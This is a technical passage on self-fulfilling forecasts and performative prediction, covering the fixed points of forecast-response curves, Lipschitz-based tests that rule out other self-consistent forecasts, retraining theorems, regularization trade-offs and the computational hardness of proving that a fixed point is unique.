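If the intended forecast is 94.6 percent, this response does far better in a local test than the startup curve did. As the forecast rises from 85 to 100 percent, the outcome rises only from 93.7 to 94.8 percent. Starting from 85 percent, two revisions bring the forecast within about a tenth of a percentage point of the fixed point. But a first forecast of 49 percent leads to 47, 43, 32, 14 and 6 percent on successive revisions, and the two outer fixed points are nearly 90 percentage points apart. From the local test alone, the developers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the forecast barely influences the outcome.

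A slope near zero can mean that people ignore the forecast, or that almost everyone who was going to react to it already has. Measurements near the published forecast can't be used to tell these cases apart, and the local test is easiest to pass where the response has levelled off near its limit.

A flat region at each end also appears in models that start from people's motives. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) studies groups whose members decide whether to keep questioning established routines. Members suspect a questioner of being a troublemaker when few people ask questions, but see questioning as ordinary diligence when many do. In the worked example, the share of members who keep up independent judgment can settle at about 2 percent or 74 percent, with an unstable fixed point at 17 percent. An observer who hears a question would be correct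 to put the chance that it comes from a troublemaker at 92 percent in the low state and 25 percent in the high state.

Galindo-Silva confirmed the fixed points with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't create or hide a crossing. The parameters are invented, though, and all three fixed points exist only in a narrow range, when unfamiliar situations make up between 6.7 and 14.3 percent of cases. Below that range only the low state exists, and above it only the high one. The number of self-consistent forecasts can therefore change when the surroundings change, even if nobody alters the forecasting system.

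### Why three and not two

All these examples have three fixed points. The number of fixed points must be odd whenever f is continuous, takes values between 0 and 1, and has a slope other than 1 at every fixed point, and neither 0 nor 1 is a fixed point.

The proof uses the sign of the gap f(p) − p as p goes from 0 to 1. As in Simon's proof, the gap can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Neither end is a fixed point, so the gap is positive at 0 and negative at 1. At a fixed point where the slope of f is below 1, the gap changes from positive to negative and the curve crosses the diagonal downwards, while a slope above 1 means the gap changes from negative to positive and the curve crosses upwards.

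The gap can't change sign anywhere else, so downward and upward crossings must alternate. The gap starts positive and ends negative, so the first and last crossings are both downward, and the total number of crossings is odd. There can't be infinitely many, because they would have to accumulate at some fixed point, and a fixed point where the slope isn't 1 is isolated.

If the slope is below 1 at every fixed point, there is exactly one fixed point, because two downward crossings would need an upward crossing between them, where the slope is at least 1. The developers can't apply this test locally, because they would need to know the slope at every fixed point, including any they haven't found.

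By this rule, if the slope at a fixed point is above 1, there is at least one more fixed point on each side. Someone who tested the startup forecast only around 80 percent and measured a slope of 1.17 could therefore conclude that a higher and a lower forecast are also self-consistent. A slope below 1 shows only that the number of other fixed points is even, and it may be zero.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for a market in which a trader may try to influence the result. The paper calls a fixed point stable if the gap is at least zero just to its left and at most zero just to its right. It proves that at least one stable fixed point exists and bases its analysis on the smallest one. Choosing the smallest is a separate modelling decision that doesn't follow from the crossing argument.

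The number of self-consistent forecasts can depend on whether the curve is continuous. Suppose investors fund the startup only if the forecast is above 60 percent, and its chance of success is 80 percent with their money and 20 percent without it. Then 20 and 80 percent are both correct forecasts, and the slope is zero at each. There is no third correct forecast because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 60 percent. A downward jump can remove fixed points altogether, as it did for the doctors who treat every patient above a risk threshold.

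A fixed point can also lie at an endpoint without being a crossing. The response f(p) = p(1.5 − p) has fixed points at 0 and 0.5, but it crosses the diagonal only at 0.5, because the curve starts on the diagonal at 0 and rises above it. Models in which nothing happens if nobody expects it to happen often have a fixed point at zero. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models how far trading partners fulfil their deliveries under sanctions. Its model has a fixed point at total collapse as well as the one the analysis selects. The paper uses a contraction argument to prove uniqueness, but only on a set of positive outcomes that excludes collapse.

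The inflation model with the smooth interest-rate rule had two steady states because nothing kept its outcomes within a fixed range. Below the trap, lower expected inflation produced even lower actual inflation, so the curve started below the diagonal and crossed it once upwards and once downwards. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a curve for probabilities with the same two crossings would have to meet the diagonal a third time.

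When developers know the general shape of a response, they can sometimes count its fixed points by checking the outcome at two forecasts. Galindo-Silva considers a response whose slope is above 1 on a single stretch of the range and below 1 everywhere else. It has exactly three fixed points if the outcome is below the forecast at the start of the stretch and above the forecast at the end. The logistic example is steeper than 1 between forecasts of 32 and 68 percent. A forecast of 32 percent leads to an outcome of 14 percent, and a forecast of 68 percent leads to 86 percent, so the example has three fixed points.

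### Clearing the range with a few distant tests

A slope below 1 over the whole range rules out a second fixed point anywhere in that range, however steeply the curve falls. If the Lipschitz constant L is also below 1, the fixed point lies within |f(q) − q|/(1 − L) of any test forecast q, so a single test is enough to locate it approximately. In the first petrol example, L was 0.5 and a forecast of 20 percent produced a risk of 15 percent. The fixed point therefore had to lie within 10 percentage points of 20 percent, and it was at 10 percent.

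Many responses are steeper than 1 somewhere and still have only one fixed point. To show that a response has only one, developers need evidence from the rest of the range. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point, that proving a model is the best one requires comparing it with every alternative. Proving uniqueness requires the same kind of search, and a bound on the slope makes that search finite.

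Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L over the whole range and the developers test a forecast q. If

|f(q) − q| > (L + 1)d,

then no fixed point lies within a distance d of q. To see why, suppose there were a fixed point p that close. Moving the forecast from p to q would move the outcome by at most Ld, and the forecast itself would have moved by at most d. Forecast and outcome were equal at p, so at q they could differ by at most (L + 1)d, which contradicts the measurement. Each test with a large gap therefore clears a whole interval.

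Take the response

f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5·s(12(p − 0.4)).

The curve's fixed point is about 0.949, where the curve is almost flat. Its steepest slope is 0.5 × 12 × 1/4 = 1.5, so it is not a contraction on the whole range, and Banach's theorem doesn't establish that the fixed point is unique. With L = 1.5, each test clears a distance equal to the gap divided by 2.5. The table shows nine tests in percent, with the cleared ranges rounded.

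| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | No fixed point between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 0 and 18 |
| 10 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 0 and 24 |
| 20 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 9 and 31 |
| 30 | 56.6 | 26.6 | 20 and 40 |
| 40 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 28 and 52 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 33.4 | 37 and 63 |
| 60 | 90.8 | 30.8 | 48 and 72 |
| 70 | 93.7 | 23.7 | 61 and 79 |
| 80 | 94.6 | 14.6 | 75 and 85 |

The intervals overlap and cover everything from 0 to 85 percent, so there is no fixed point in that range. Above 85 percent the slope is never more than 0.03, so there can be at most one fixed point there. A continuous response must have at least one, so 94.9 percent is the only one. This proves global uniqueness with only nine distant forecasts and two bounds on the slope.

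The tests would give a different result for the earlier logistic response, whose outer fixed points are at 5.4 and 94.6 percent. A forecast of 60 percent leads to an outcome of 74 percent, and a forecast of 40 percent leads to 26 percent. The outcome is above the forecast at 60 and below it at 40, so the developers would know that another fixed point lies between them. Local tests would hardly have distinguished the two curves, because their outcomes differ by less than one percentage point for forecasts between 90 and 100 percent.

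Real tests give frequencies rather than exact probabilities, so the developers must also allow for sampling error. In the table, the test at 80 percent leaves the least room for it. The gap there is 14.6 points, and it must exceed 12.5 to rule out other self-consistent values up to 85 percent. About 500 observations at that forecast would make the usual margin of error small enough. Forecasts that are almost self-consistent require far more observations. On the startup curve, where L is about 1.33, even a perfectly measured test at 85 percent rules out self-consistent values only within about 0.2 points on either side.

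*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses a closely related method for a different purpose, to find a model that performs well on the data it produces. The paper uses the standard limit on how far the data can shift to bound the performance of models nobody has deployed, so its algorithm can discard whole regions of poor models without trying any model nearby. The whole-range test applies the same idea to fixed points.

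If the response never falls as the forecast rises, the developers can check for global uniqueness without a slope bound by running the revision process once from 0 and once from 100 percent. The sequence from 0 can't pass any fixed point on its way up, because a forecast below a fixed point always leads to an outcome no higher than that fixed point. For the same reason, the sequence from 100 can't pass one on its way down. On the curve with one fixed point, the first sequence is 0, 45.4, 77.8, 94.5 and 94.9, and the second reaches 94.9 in two steps. Because both sequences stop at 94.9, it is the only fixed point. On the logistic curve with three fixed points, the sequences stop at different values, 5.4 and 94.6. To use this method, the developers have to publish forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, and they have to know that the response doesn't decrease anywhere between the forecasts they try.

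### Where a slope bound could come from

The whole-range test is only as reliable as the value used for L. One possible source for that value is a theory of how people choose. In a logit model, people usually pick the option with the higher payoff but sometimes don't, and a number β measures how sharply they respond to a difference in payoffs. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) shows how a known β limits the slope everywhere, including at forecasts nobody has tested. In the simplest case there are two options, and each becomes more attractive as more people choose it. If β is at most 2, an even split is the only fixed point. Above 2 there are two more, which at β = 3 are splits of about 93 to 7 in either direction.

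Older proofs used a bound on the slope that was twice as large as necessary, so they established uniqueness only for β below 1. Wang uses the exact bound, which extends the proof to larger values of β. A bound that is too high can leave true cases of uniqueness unproved, but it cannot lead to a false proof. Even the exact bound depends on β being the same at every forecast, and drivers who respond calmly to a 10 percent chance of a petrol shortage may respond very differently to an 80 percent chance.

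Another source is the number of people who see the forecast. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that for a traffic app the sensitivity is roughly proportional to the number of users. Suppose the logistic response with a steepest slope of 2.7 describes the case where everyone sees the forecast. If only a third of people see it and the rest behave as before, the steepest slope falls to 0.9, so there is only one fixed point. This calculation fails if the people who don't see the forecast copy those who do, as when drivers join a queue because others have joined it.

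Limited reach can also cap the forecast's total effect, which may be easier to defend than a limit on the slope. If the outcome can't fall below 45 percent whatever the forecast, no forecast below 45 percent can be a fixed point. In the nine-test example, that would rule out about half the range before any testing.

Developers could instead assume a formula for the whole curve and fit it to their data. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) takes this approach to people who change their characteristics in response to a classifier. The paper acknowledges that data available before deployment can't test whether the assumed form holds outside the sampled range. Under that assumption, it calculates how much the estimation error grows with distance from the range. This error bound covers errors in the formula's parameters, but not errors from using the wrong formula.

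The most tempting shortcut is to use the largest slope measured near the intended forecast as L, which can lead developers to conclude wrongly that a fixed point is unique. On the logistic curve with three fixed points, slopes between 85 and 100 percent never exceed 0.16. If the developers took 0.16 as L for the whole range, they would be assuming a contraction everywhere and would infer uniqueness without testing any distant forecast. A distant test could also mislead them. At a forecast of 60 percent, the gap is 14.2 points. With L = 0.16, this gap appears to rule out fixed points between about 48 and 72 percent, including the one at 50. With the correct value of 2.7, it rules them out only between about 56 and 64 percent.

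Spreading the tests out helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the nine-test table, the steepest slope between neighbouring forecasts is 1.34, while the true maximum is 1.5. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) explains why this is unavoidable. A known Lipschitz constant lets a researcher rule out untested points even from noisy data. But the constant is the steepest slope over the whole range, so data that leave some points unsampled can give only a lower bound on it. Keslin proves that a lower confidence bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, but this doesn't guarantee that the bound is close after nine points.

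*Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem in performative prediction, where the sensitivity parameter describes the entire response and developers would find it hard to measure in advance. The paper's algorithms can search for a good model without the parameter, but their performance guarantees still contain it. Developers could therefore run the search but couldn't use it to rule out other self-consistent values in the untested gaps. With several forecasts there are more gaps, and *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that the Lipschitz constant becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows.

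Developers who can't establish L could at least report the value above which their proof fails. In the nine-test example, the intervals still reach 85 percent for any L up to about 1.9. A critic would then have to argue that people react more sharply than that somewhere in the range, which is more useful to debate than whether the tests "covered" it.

Perdomo describes school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cutoff. The response jumps at the cutoff, so no Lipschitz constant L exists. If people use different cutoffs, the jump can smooth out. Suppose again that investors' money raises a startup's chance from 20 to 80 percent, but that each investor has a separate cutoff. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between 50 and 70 percent, the startup's chance rises 60 points as the forecast rises 20, a slope of 3, and a third fixed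 point appears at 65 percent. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the slope is 0.6 everywhere and the only fixed point is 50 percent. The developers could ask investors about their cutoffs before publishing a forecast, though they would have to trust the investors to act as they say.

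## Retraining a deployed model

The petrol ministry published one number and revised it by hand. A lender or a video platform usually deploys a model with many parameters, collects data on how people respond, and fits the model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about when this process has a single end point, and much of the later research on performative prediction builds on it. The theorem can establish global uniqueness, but one of its conditions concerns how people would respond to every model the developer could deploy, including those nobody has tried.

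### The theorem and its conditions

Let θ be the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce after the developer deploys that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z. Retraining replaces θ with

G(θ) = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over data from D(θ).

Retraining searches over φ while holding fixed the data that θ produced. G is the retraining map, and a model θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

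One of the theorem's three constants is the sensitivity ε, which limits how much the data can change with the model. For every pair of models θ and θ′, the distance between the data distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

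The other two constants, γ and β, describe the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward in the parameters at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. Each dataset then has exactly one best model, and the gradient's magnitude is at least γ times the distance from that model. The loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point.

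To see how the constants combine, take two models θ and θ′ and retrain each of them. At G(θ′), the average gradient on data from D(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit to those data. Now swap in the data from D(θ). The swap changes the gradient by at most β times the distance between the two distributions, so by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. But G(θ) is the best fit to the new data, so by strong convexity the gradient at G(θ′) must be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Together these give

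‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

The same bound holds if the parameters must stay in a closed convex set. When εβ/γ is below 1, the retraining map is a contraction on the whole set of models. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The sensitivity bound rules out a second stable model only if it holds between that model and the deployed one, however far apart they are. If the developer knows ε only for models near the deployed one, the argument rules out only other stable models in that region.

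Informal descriptions of sensitivity make this easy to miss. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe sensitivity as the response to small changes in the model, then define it formally over all pairs of models. The two definitions agree if the small changes can start from any model, but not if they all start from the model in use. In the first case, a developer could split the line between two distant models into short steps and add up the effects.

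Strong convexity also matters for uniqueness. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals ε times the deployed θ. However small ε is, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at 0. If we reverse the sign of the loss, retraining moves every positive model to 1 and every negative one to −1, and the models −1, 0 and 1 are all stable. So without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can produce several stable models. Developers choose the loss and can calculate its curvature, but ε is harder to determine because it depends on how people would react to models nobody has released.

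### A sensitivity estimate that is too local

Suppose the forecast is a single published probability p, the outcome z is 1 or 0, and the loss is ½(p − z)². The best-fitting forecast is then the frequency of the outcome, so the retraining map is the response function f. In the theorem, β and γ both equal 1, and ε is the Lipschitz constant of f.

The logistic curve with stable forecasts at 5.4, 50 and 94.6 percent has a sensitivity of about 0.05 near 94.6. Developers who put that number into the theorem will wrongly conclude that no other forecast is stable. They would reach the same wrong conclusion by using a nearby slope for L. The true constant is 2.7, so the theorem doesn't apply.

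In *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) try to make sensitivity easier to measure by defining it through a model's prediction errors. This is more practical than estimating an earth mover's distance, but either way the measured value covers only models that the developer has deployed. Their convergence proof applies the sensitivity bound to pairs of models that include the stable model, which the developer has yet to find.

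Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between any stable model and any performative optimum, meaning a model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For a probability and the squared loss above, L is 1 and the limit is 2ε. Rivals are possible only when ε is at least 1, which makes the limit at least 2. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the theorem does not rule out any rivals in this case.

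### What a local bound does prove

A local bound can still prove that a stable model is unique within a region. Suppose retraining is a contraction with constant k on the ball of radius R around a model c, and moves c by at most (1 − k)R. Retraining any model θ in the ball gives a model G(θ) that is at most kR from G(c), which is itself at most (1 − k)R from c. G(θ) is therefore at most kR + (1 − k)R = R from c, so retraining never leaves the ball. By Banach's theorem, the ball contains exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining from anywhere in the ball converges to it.

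On the logistic curve, let c be 90 percent and R be 15 points, which gives a range from 75 to 100 percent when capped at 100. The slope there never exceeds 0.49, so the proof allows the centre to move by up to 7.6 points. It moves by 4.3, from 90 to 94.3. This proves that there is exactly one stable forecast between 75 and 100 percent, but does not show whether there are others below 75.

The ball could be larger, but it can extend down only to about 68 percent, where the slope reaches 1. The nearest other stable forecast is at 50 percent. There are none between 50 and 68 percent, but the method can't prove this.

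A certified ball is enough if the developers know that every future revision will start inside it, because the distant stable points will then never matter. But a news event that changes what people believe, or a relaunch with a different initial model, could start the process outside the ball. A ball is also harder to certify for models with many parameters, because k has to hold for all pairs of models in it, while ordinary retraining follows a single path through the ball and leaves almost every direction untested.

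### Why linear models hide the problem

Zhong and colleagues observe that research on performative prediction has mostly used linear examples. In a typical one, Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin, the deployed parameter θ shifts the odds in proportion to its size. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, where μ is the part of the pattern that doesn't depend on the model. The only stable value is μ/(1 − ε).

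A straight line with a slope other than 1 meets the diagonal exactly once. Its slope is the same everywhere, so measuring it near the deployed model is enough, and local uniqueness implies global uniqueness. Likewise, an affine map with many parameters has exactly one fixed point unless 1 is an eigenvalue of its slope matrix.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) uses an affine map to study strong feedback. In the paper's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Average watch time is s + bh, where h is the prediction, s is what the video's own quality contributes, and b is the strength of the feedback. For any b other than 1, the only stable prediction is s/(1 − b). Hardt lets s and b differ between videos, but each video's average watch time is still a straight-line function of its prediction.

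With strong feedback, that single solution can be impossible. If s is 3 minutes and b is 2, the only stable prediction is −3 minutes, but watch time can't be negative. It also can't exceed the length of the video. If the video lasts 20 minutes and the response levels off there, the only stable prediction is 20 minutes.

Limits can also add stable points. The line 2p − 0.5 meets the diagonal only at 0.5, but clipping its output to between 0 and 1 adds fixed points at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 gives −0.5, which clipping raises to 0, and a forecast of 1 gives 1.5, which clipping lowers to 1. Retraining from 0.55 gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. The slope at 1 is zero, so a local test there would find no feedback.

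Clipping creates extra fixed points here because the line has a slope above 1 and crosses the diagonal inside the range. If the slope were below 1, clipping couldn't create them, because it never moves two predictions further apart. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so no response can follow a line this steep over that whole range.

### What regularization costs

Developers can make almost any retraining process converge by adding a penalty on large predictions. In Hardt's version, the platform minimises the squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, which changes the retraining map to (s + bh)/(1 + δ). Retraining converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough δ ensures convergence however strong the feedback is.

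The penalty also moves the fixed point. With s = 3, b = 2 and δ = 4, the unlimited model now settles at a prediction of 1 minute, but actual watch time at that prediction is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 minutes. In general, the outcome is (1 + δ) times the prediction. If b and δ are the same for every video, the predictions still rank the videos correctly, which may be all the platform needs, but a ministry that publishes probabilities needs them to be accurate.

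Hardt shows how to recover the original stable point. The ratio between two successive changes in the model gives b, which can then be used to calculate the stable point. This method depends on a constant slope, which the logistic curve does not have. On that curve without a penalty, retraining from 60 percent gives 74.2 and then 90.3 percent. The second change is 1.14 times the first, and the formula puts the stable forecast at −42 percent.

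On a curve with several fixed points, a penalty can decide which one remains. Take the clipped map with fixed points at 0, 50 and 100 percent, and add a penalty of 1.5 times the squared distance from some target forecast. The steepest slope falls from 2 to 0.8, so retraining now has exactly one end point. That end point depends on the target:

| Target of the penalty (%) | Forecast after retraining (%) | Outcome (%) |
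|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 82 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty doesn't change how people respond to forecasts, so the same three self-consistent forecasts would still come true. It makes retraining end at a single forecast, but that forecast is wrong unless the target is itself self-consistent.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that extra regularization can eliminate meaningful equilibria. The same concern applies to Zhong and colleagues' condition for convergence, εC < 1. The developer sets C, the weight on prediction errors relative to a penalty on large parameters. Lowering C helps meet the condition, but the data then have less influence on the model.

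### Conditions on predictions instead of parameters

Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between two models by their parameters, which works poorly for neural networks. Two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and the public reacts to the predictions. A network's loss is also rarely convex in its parameters, although squared error is convex in its predictions.

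Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore restated the theorem in terms of predictions. Their condition is

√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

Here ε compares the change in the data, measured by the chi-squared divergence, with the squared difference between two models' predictions. C limits how much rarer a deployment can make the cases on which two models disagree. M is the steepest gradient of the loss and γ is its curvature, both with respect to the prediction. If the condition holds and any average of two allowed prediction functions is also allowed, only one set of predictions is stable. The average of two networks of a fixed size generally isn't a network of that size. For such networks, a stricter condition guarantees that retraining ends near a unique stable classifier, at a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate it.

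The bounds still have to hold for every pair of prediction functions, but a developer might obtain them without testing every pair, as Mofakhami and colleagues' main example shows. A system rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk and lies between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with new features drawn at random from the original population. From this description, Mofakhami and colleagues prove that ε and C are both at most 1/δ. With squared error, the condition becomes (1 − δ)/δ < 1, so δ must be above 0.5. The version for neural networks requires δ to be above about 0.67.

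These constants are global because they follow from an assumed rule of behaviour, and they are only as reliable as that rule. Everyone faces a rejection probability of at least δ, so the guarantee covers only systems that reject even their best applicants more than half the time. In simulations with credit data and a small neural network, retraining converged when δ was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theory predicted. Each run finds one stable classifier, so only the proof can show that there are no others.

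In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed C from the condition by measuring differences between predictions on the data that the deployed model produces. They also proved that ordinary retraining can't have a better general guarantee under either their assumptions or those of Perdomo and colleagues.

They then changed the retraining process. If each new model trains on an average of the last two datasets, convergence extends to values of √ε·M/γ up to about 1.155 when C is close to 1. Including the older data doesn't change which models are stable, and the extended theorem guarantees convergence to a stable point but not that the point is unique. In that extra range, a developer could see retraining settle reliably and still not know whether another stable model exists.

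### When several developers retrain at once

A single constant can also be too crude when several developers affect one another's data. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) replace the constant with a matrix Γ. The entry in row i and column j limits how far developer i's retrained model can move when developer j's deployed model moves by one unit. If the spectral radius of Γ (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, exactly one combination of models is stable.

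The proof resembles the earlier one. If two combinations were stable, we could list the distance between each developer's model in one and its model in the other. Multiplying this list by Γ gives a new list in which no entry is smaller than before. But multiplying by Γ repeatedly shrinks the list towards zero, so the distances must all be zero.

In their ring example, each of k developers affects only the next one, with strength c. The matrix has a spectral radius of c, while a common single-number measure gives c√k. With nine developers and a strength of 0.5, the matrix condition proves uniqueness, but the single-number measure is 1.5, which is too large to prove it. A disturbance that travels all the way round the ring returns at about 0.2 percent of its original size.

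The entries of Γ must be valid for every pair of deployed combinations, so a matrix estimated near current practice has the same weakness as a local ε. Mahrous and Di Pietro also assume that parameters have no upper or lower limits. This assumption matters little below the threshold, because clipping each developer's model to such limits can't increase any of the distances. Above the threshold, clipping could produce extra equilibria that a linear analysis would miss.

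### Finding a stable model just past the threshold

When εβ/γ is at least 1, a developer might give up on uniqueness and look for any stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that just above the threshold, this problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A solution exists, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one.

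Finding a stable point can be hard even when the loss is quadratic, the data shift is affine, and every parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Retraining is then an affine map with clipping, a many-dimensional version of the earlier map that kept 2p − 0.5 between 0 and 1. Without the limits, a developer could find the stable point by solving linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues later show that the problem remains hard for other bounded convex sets of parameters.

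The precision the developer wants determines how close to 1 the difficulty begins. For values extremely close to 1, efficient methods still find approximately stable models. For somewhat larger values, any method that measures the response only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

One of their constructions blends any map T with the map that leaves everything unchanged, giving (1 − λ)x + λT(x). The blend has the same fixed points as T, but for small λ its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. With the logistic curve as T and λ = 0.01, the constant falls from 2.7 to 1.017, and the fixed points are still at 5.4, 50 and 94.6 percent. So a map with a constant barely above 1 can have fixed points almost 90 percentage points apart. Multiple fixed points would be hard to detect in such a map, because the blend shrinks every gap between forecast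 and outcome to a hundredth of its size. At a forecast of 60 percent, the gap falls from 14.2 points to 0.14.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the hardness by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. Many standard learning algorithms generate such a mixture as they run, no matter how people respond to the predictions. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at or below one half and 0 when it is above. No single forecast is stable, but a developer who alternates between one half and a number just above it does about as well as any fixed forecast could on the resulting outcomes.

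Mixtures make uniqueness harder to obtain. If two models are stable, each does at least as well as any alternative on its own data, so all of their infinitely many mixtures are stable too. Mixing models also can't always produce stability in systems that choose actions over time. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives a case in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount.

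### Deciding whether a second stable point exists

Proving that a fixed point is the only one can be much harder than finding one. Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, compared the two problems for responses that never fall when a forecast rises. On a finite scale, binary search quickly finds a fixed point of such a response.

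Uniqueness takes longer to establish. Suppose forecasts are whole percentages. A forecast of 0 comes true, and every other forecast gives an outcome one point lower than itself, except that one unknown forecast might also come exactly true. To be certain that there is no such exception, a developer has to test all 100 nonzero forecasts, because finding that one forecast misses doesn't show whether another comes true. Testing in a random order doesn't help much. The earlier shortcut of revising downward from 100 percent does work here, but it goes through 99, 98, 97 and so on, and takes just as many steps.

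If raising a forecast never lowers any outcome, a developer with several linked forecasts doesn't have to test every combination. The developer starts with the highest one. If it isn't a fixed point, at least one outcome is below its forecast. The developer can then rule out the top level of that forecast in every combination, because lowering the other forecasts can't raise the outcome, and test the highest combination that remains. Ten forecasts with 100 levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, but this method needs only about 1,000 tests.

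Dang and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can determine in every case whether a fixed point is unique, even if the developer has a complete program for computing the response. This holds even for a single forecast with a response that never falls as the forecast rises. Their proof builds a response from a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. Each whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 represents one way of setting the variables. A number is a fixed point if its setting makes the formula true, and otherwise the response is one lower. They add −1 as a known fixed point, so a second one exists exactly when some setting makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

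A similar difference exists in games. Dang and colleagues cite a proof by Gilboa and Zemel that deciding whether a two-player game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that counting the equilibria is also hard, even in symmetric two-player games.

A closely related result covers affine retraining with a floor at zero, where the stable points are the solutions of x = max(0, Ax + b). Finding them is a linear complementarity problem, which has exactly one solution for every b if and only if I − A is a P-matrix, where I is the identity matrix. Whether a matrix is a P-matrix depends on the determinants of its submatrices. For a single forecast, the condition is a slope below 1. Foniok (2007), in *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete*, sets out Coxson's proof that no efficient general test for the property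 exists unless P = NP. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) therefore treats uniqueness in such problems as a promise that can't be expected to be verified efficiently.

These results describe the worst case. A developer can compute the spectral radius of Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix quickly, and if it is below 1 and the entries are valid everywhere, there is only one stable point. The hard cases fail this test but might still have only one stable point. In those cases, a critic can disprove uniqueness by naming another stable point, which anyone who knows the response can check, but a developer usually has no comparably short proof that no other exists. *On the computational equivalence of co-NP refutations* (2021) describes the same imbalance for P-matrices, where a single submatrix is enough to show that a matrix is not a P-matrix. With 30 forecasts, a developer checking submatrices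 one by one would have more than a billion to check.

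## Several linked forecasts

A developer who publishes several forecasts can have more than one self-consistent set of them even if no forecast affects its own outcome. Suppose the petrol ministry publishes a shortage risk for each of two neighbouring towns. Drivers who read that one town may run short fill up in the other, and in this invented example the forecasts have no other effect. Let S be the saturating curve from the single-probability case, with fixed points at 5.4, 50 and 94.6 percent. The outcomes are

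f₁ = S(p₂) and f₂ = S(p₁).

Both forecasts come true when p₁ = S(p₂) and p₂ = S(p₁), so p₁ = S(S(p₁)). Because S is strictly increasing, S(p₁) > p₁ would imply S(S(p₁)) > S(p₁) > p₁, and S(p₁) < p₁ would imply S(S(p₁)) < S(p₁) < p₁. Both contradict p₁ = S(S(p₁)), so p₁ is a fixed point of S and p₂ equals p₁. There are therefore three joint fixed points, with both towns at 5.4, 50 or 94.6 percent.

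Suppose the ministry plans to forecast 94.6 percent for both towns but tests only the first town's forecast. It could publish every value from 0 to 100 percent for the first town while keeping the second town's forecast at 94.6 percent, and the first town's risk would stay at 94.6 percent. The ministry would find no feedback. To discover the other fixed points, it would have to record what happened in the second town or lower both forecasts together.

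A single forecast has at most one fixed point if the outcome always becomes less likely as the forecast rises. Linked forecasts can have more than one. If two startups compete for the same investors, for example, a high forecast for one lowers the other's chances. Suppose forecasts p₁ and p₂ lead to success probabilities f₁ = 1 − S(p₂) and f₂ = 1 − S(p₁). The forecasts then match the resulting probabilities if they are 94.6 percent for the first startup and 5.4 percent for the second, the reverse, or 50 percent for both.

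The number of distant tests needed also grows quickly with the number of forecasts. For one forecast, nine tests were enough to rule out other self-fulfilling values across most of the range. A grid with the same spacing needs 81 tests for two forecasts and about 3.5 billion for ten. Several mathematical theorems replace the grid with an assumption about the response.

### A determinant in place of a slope

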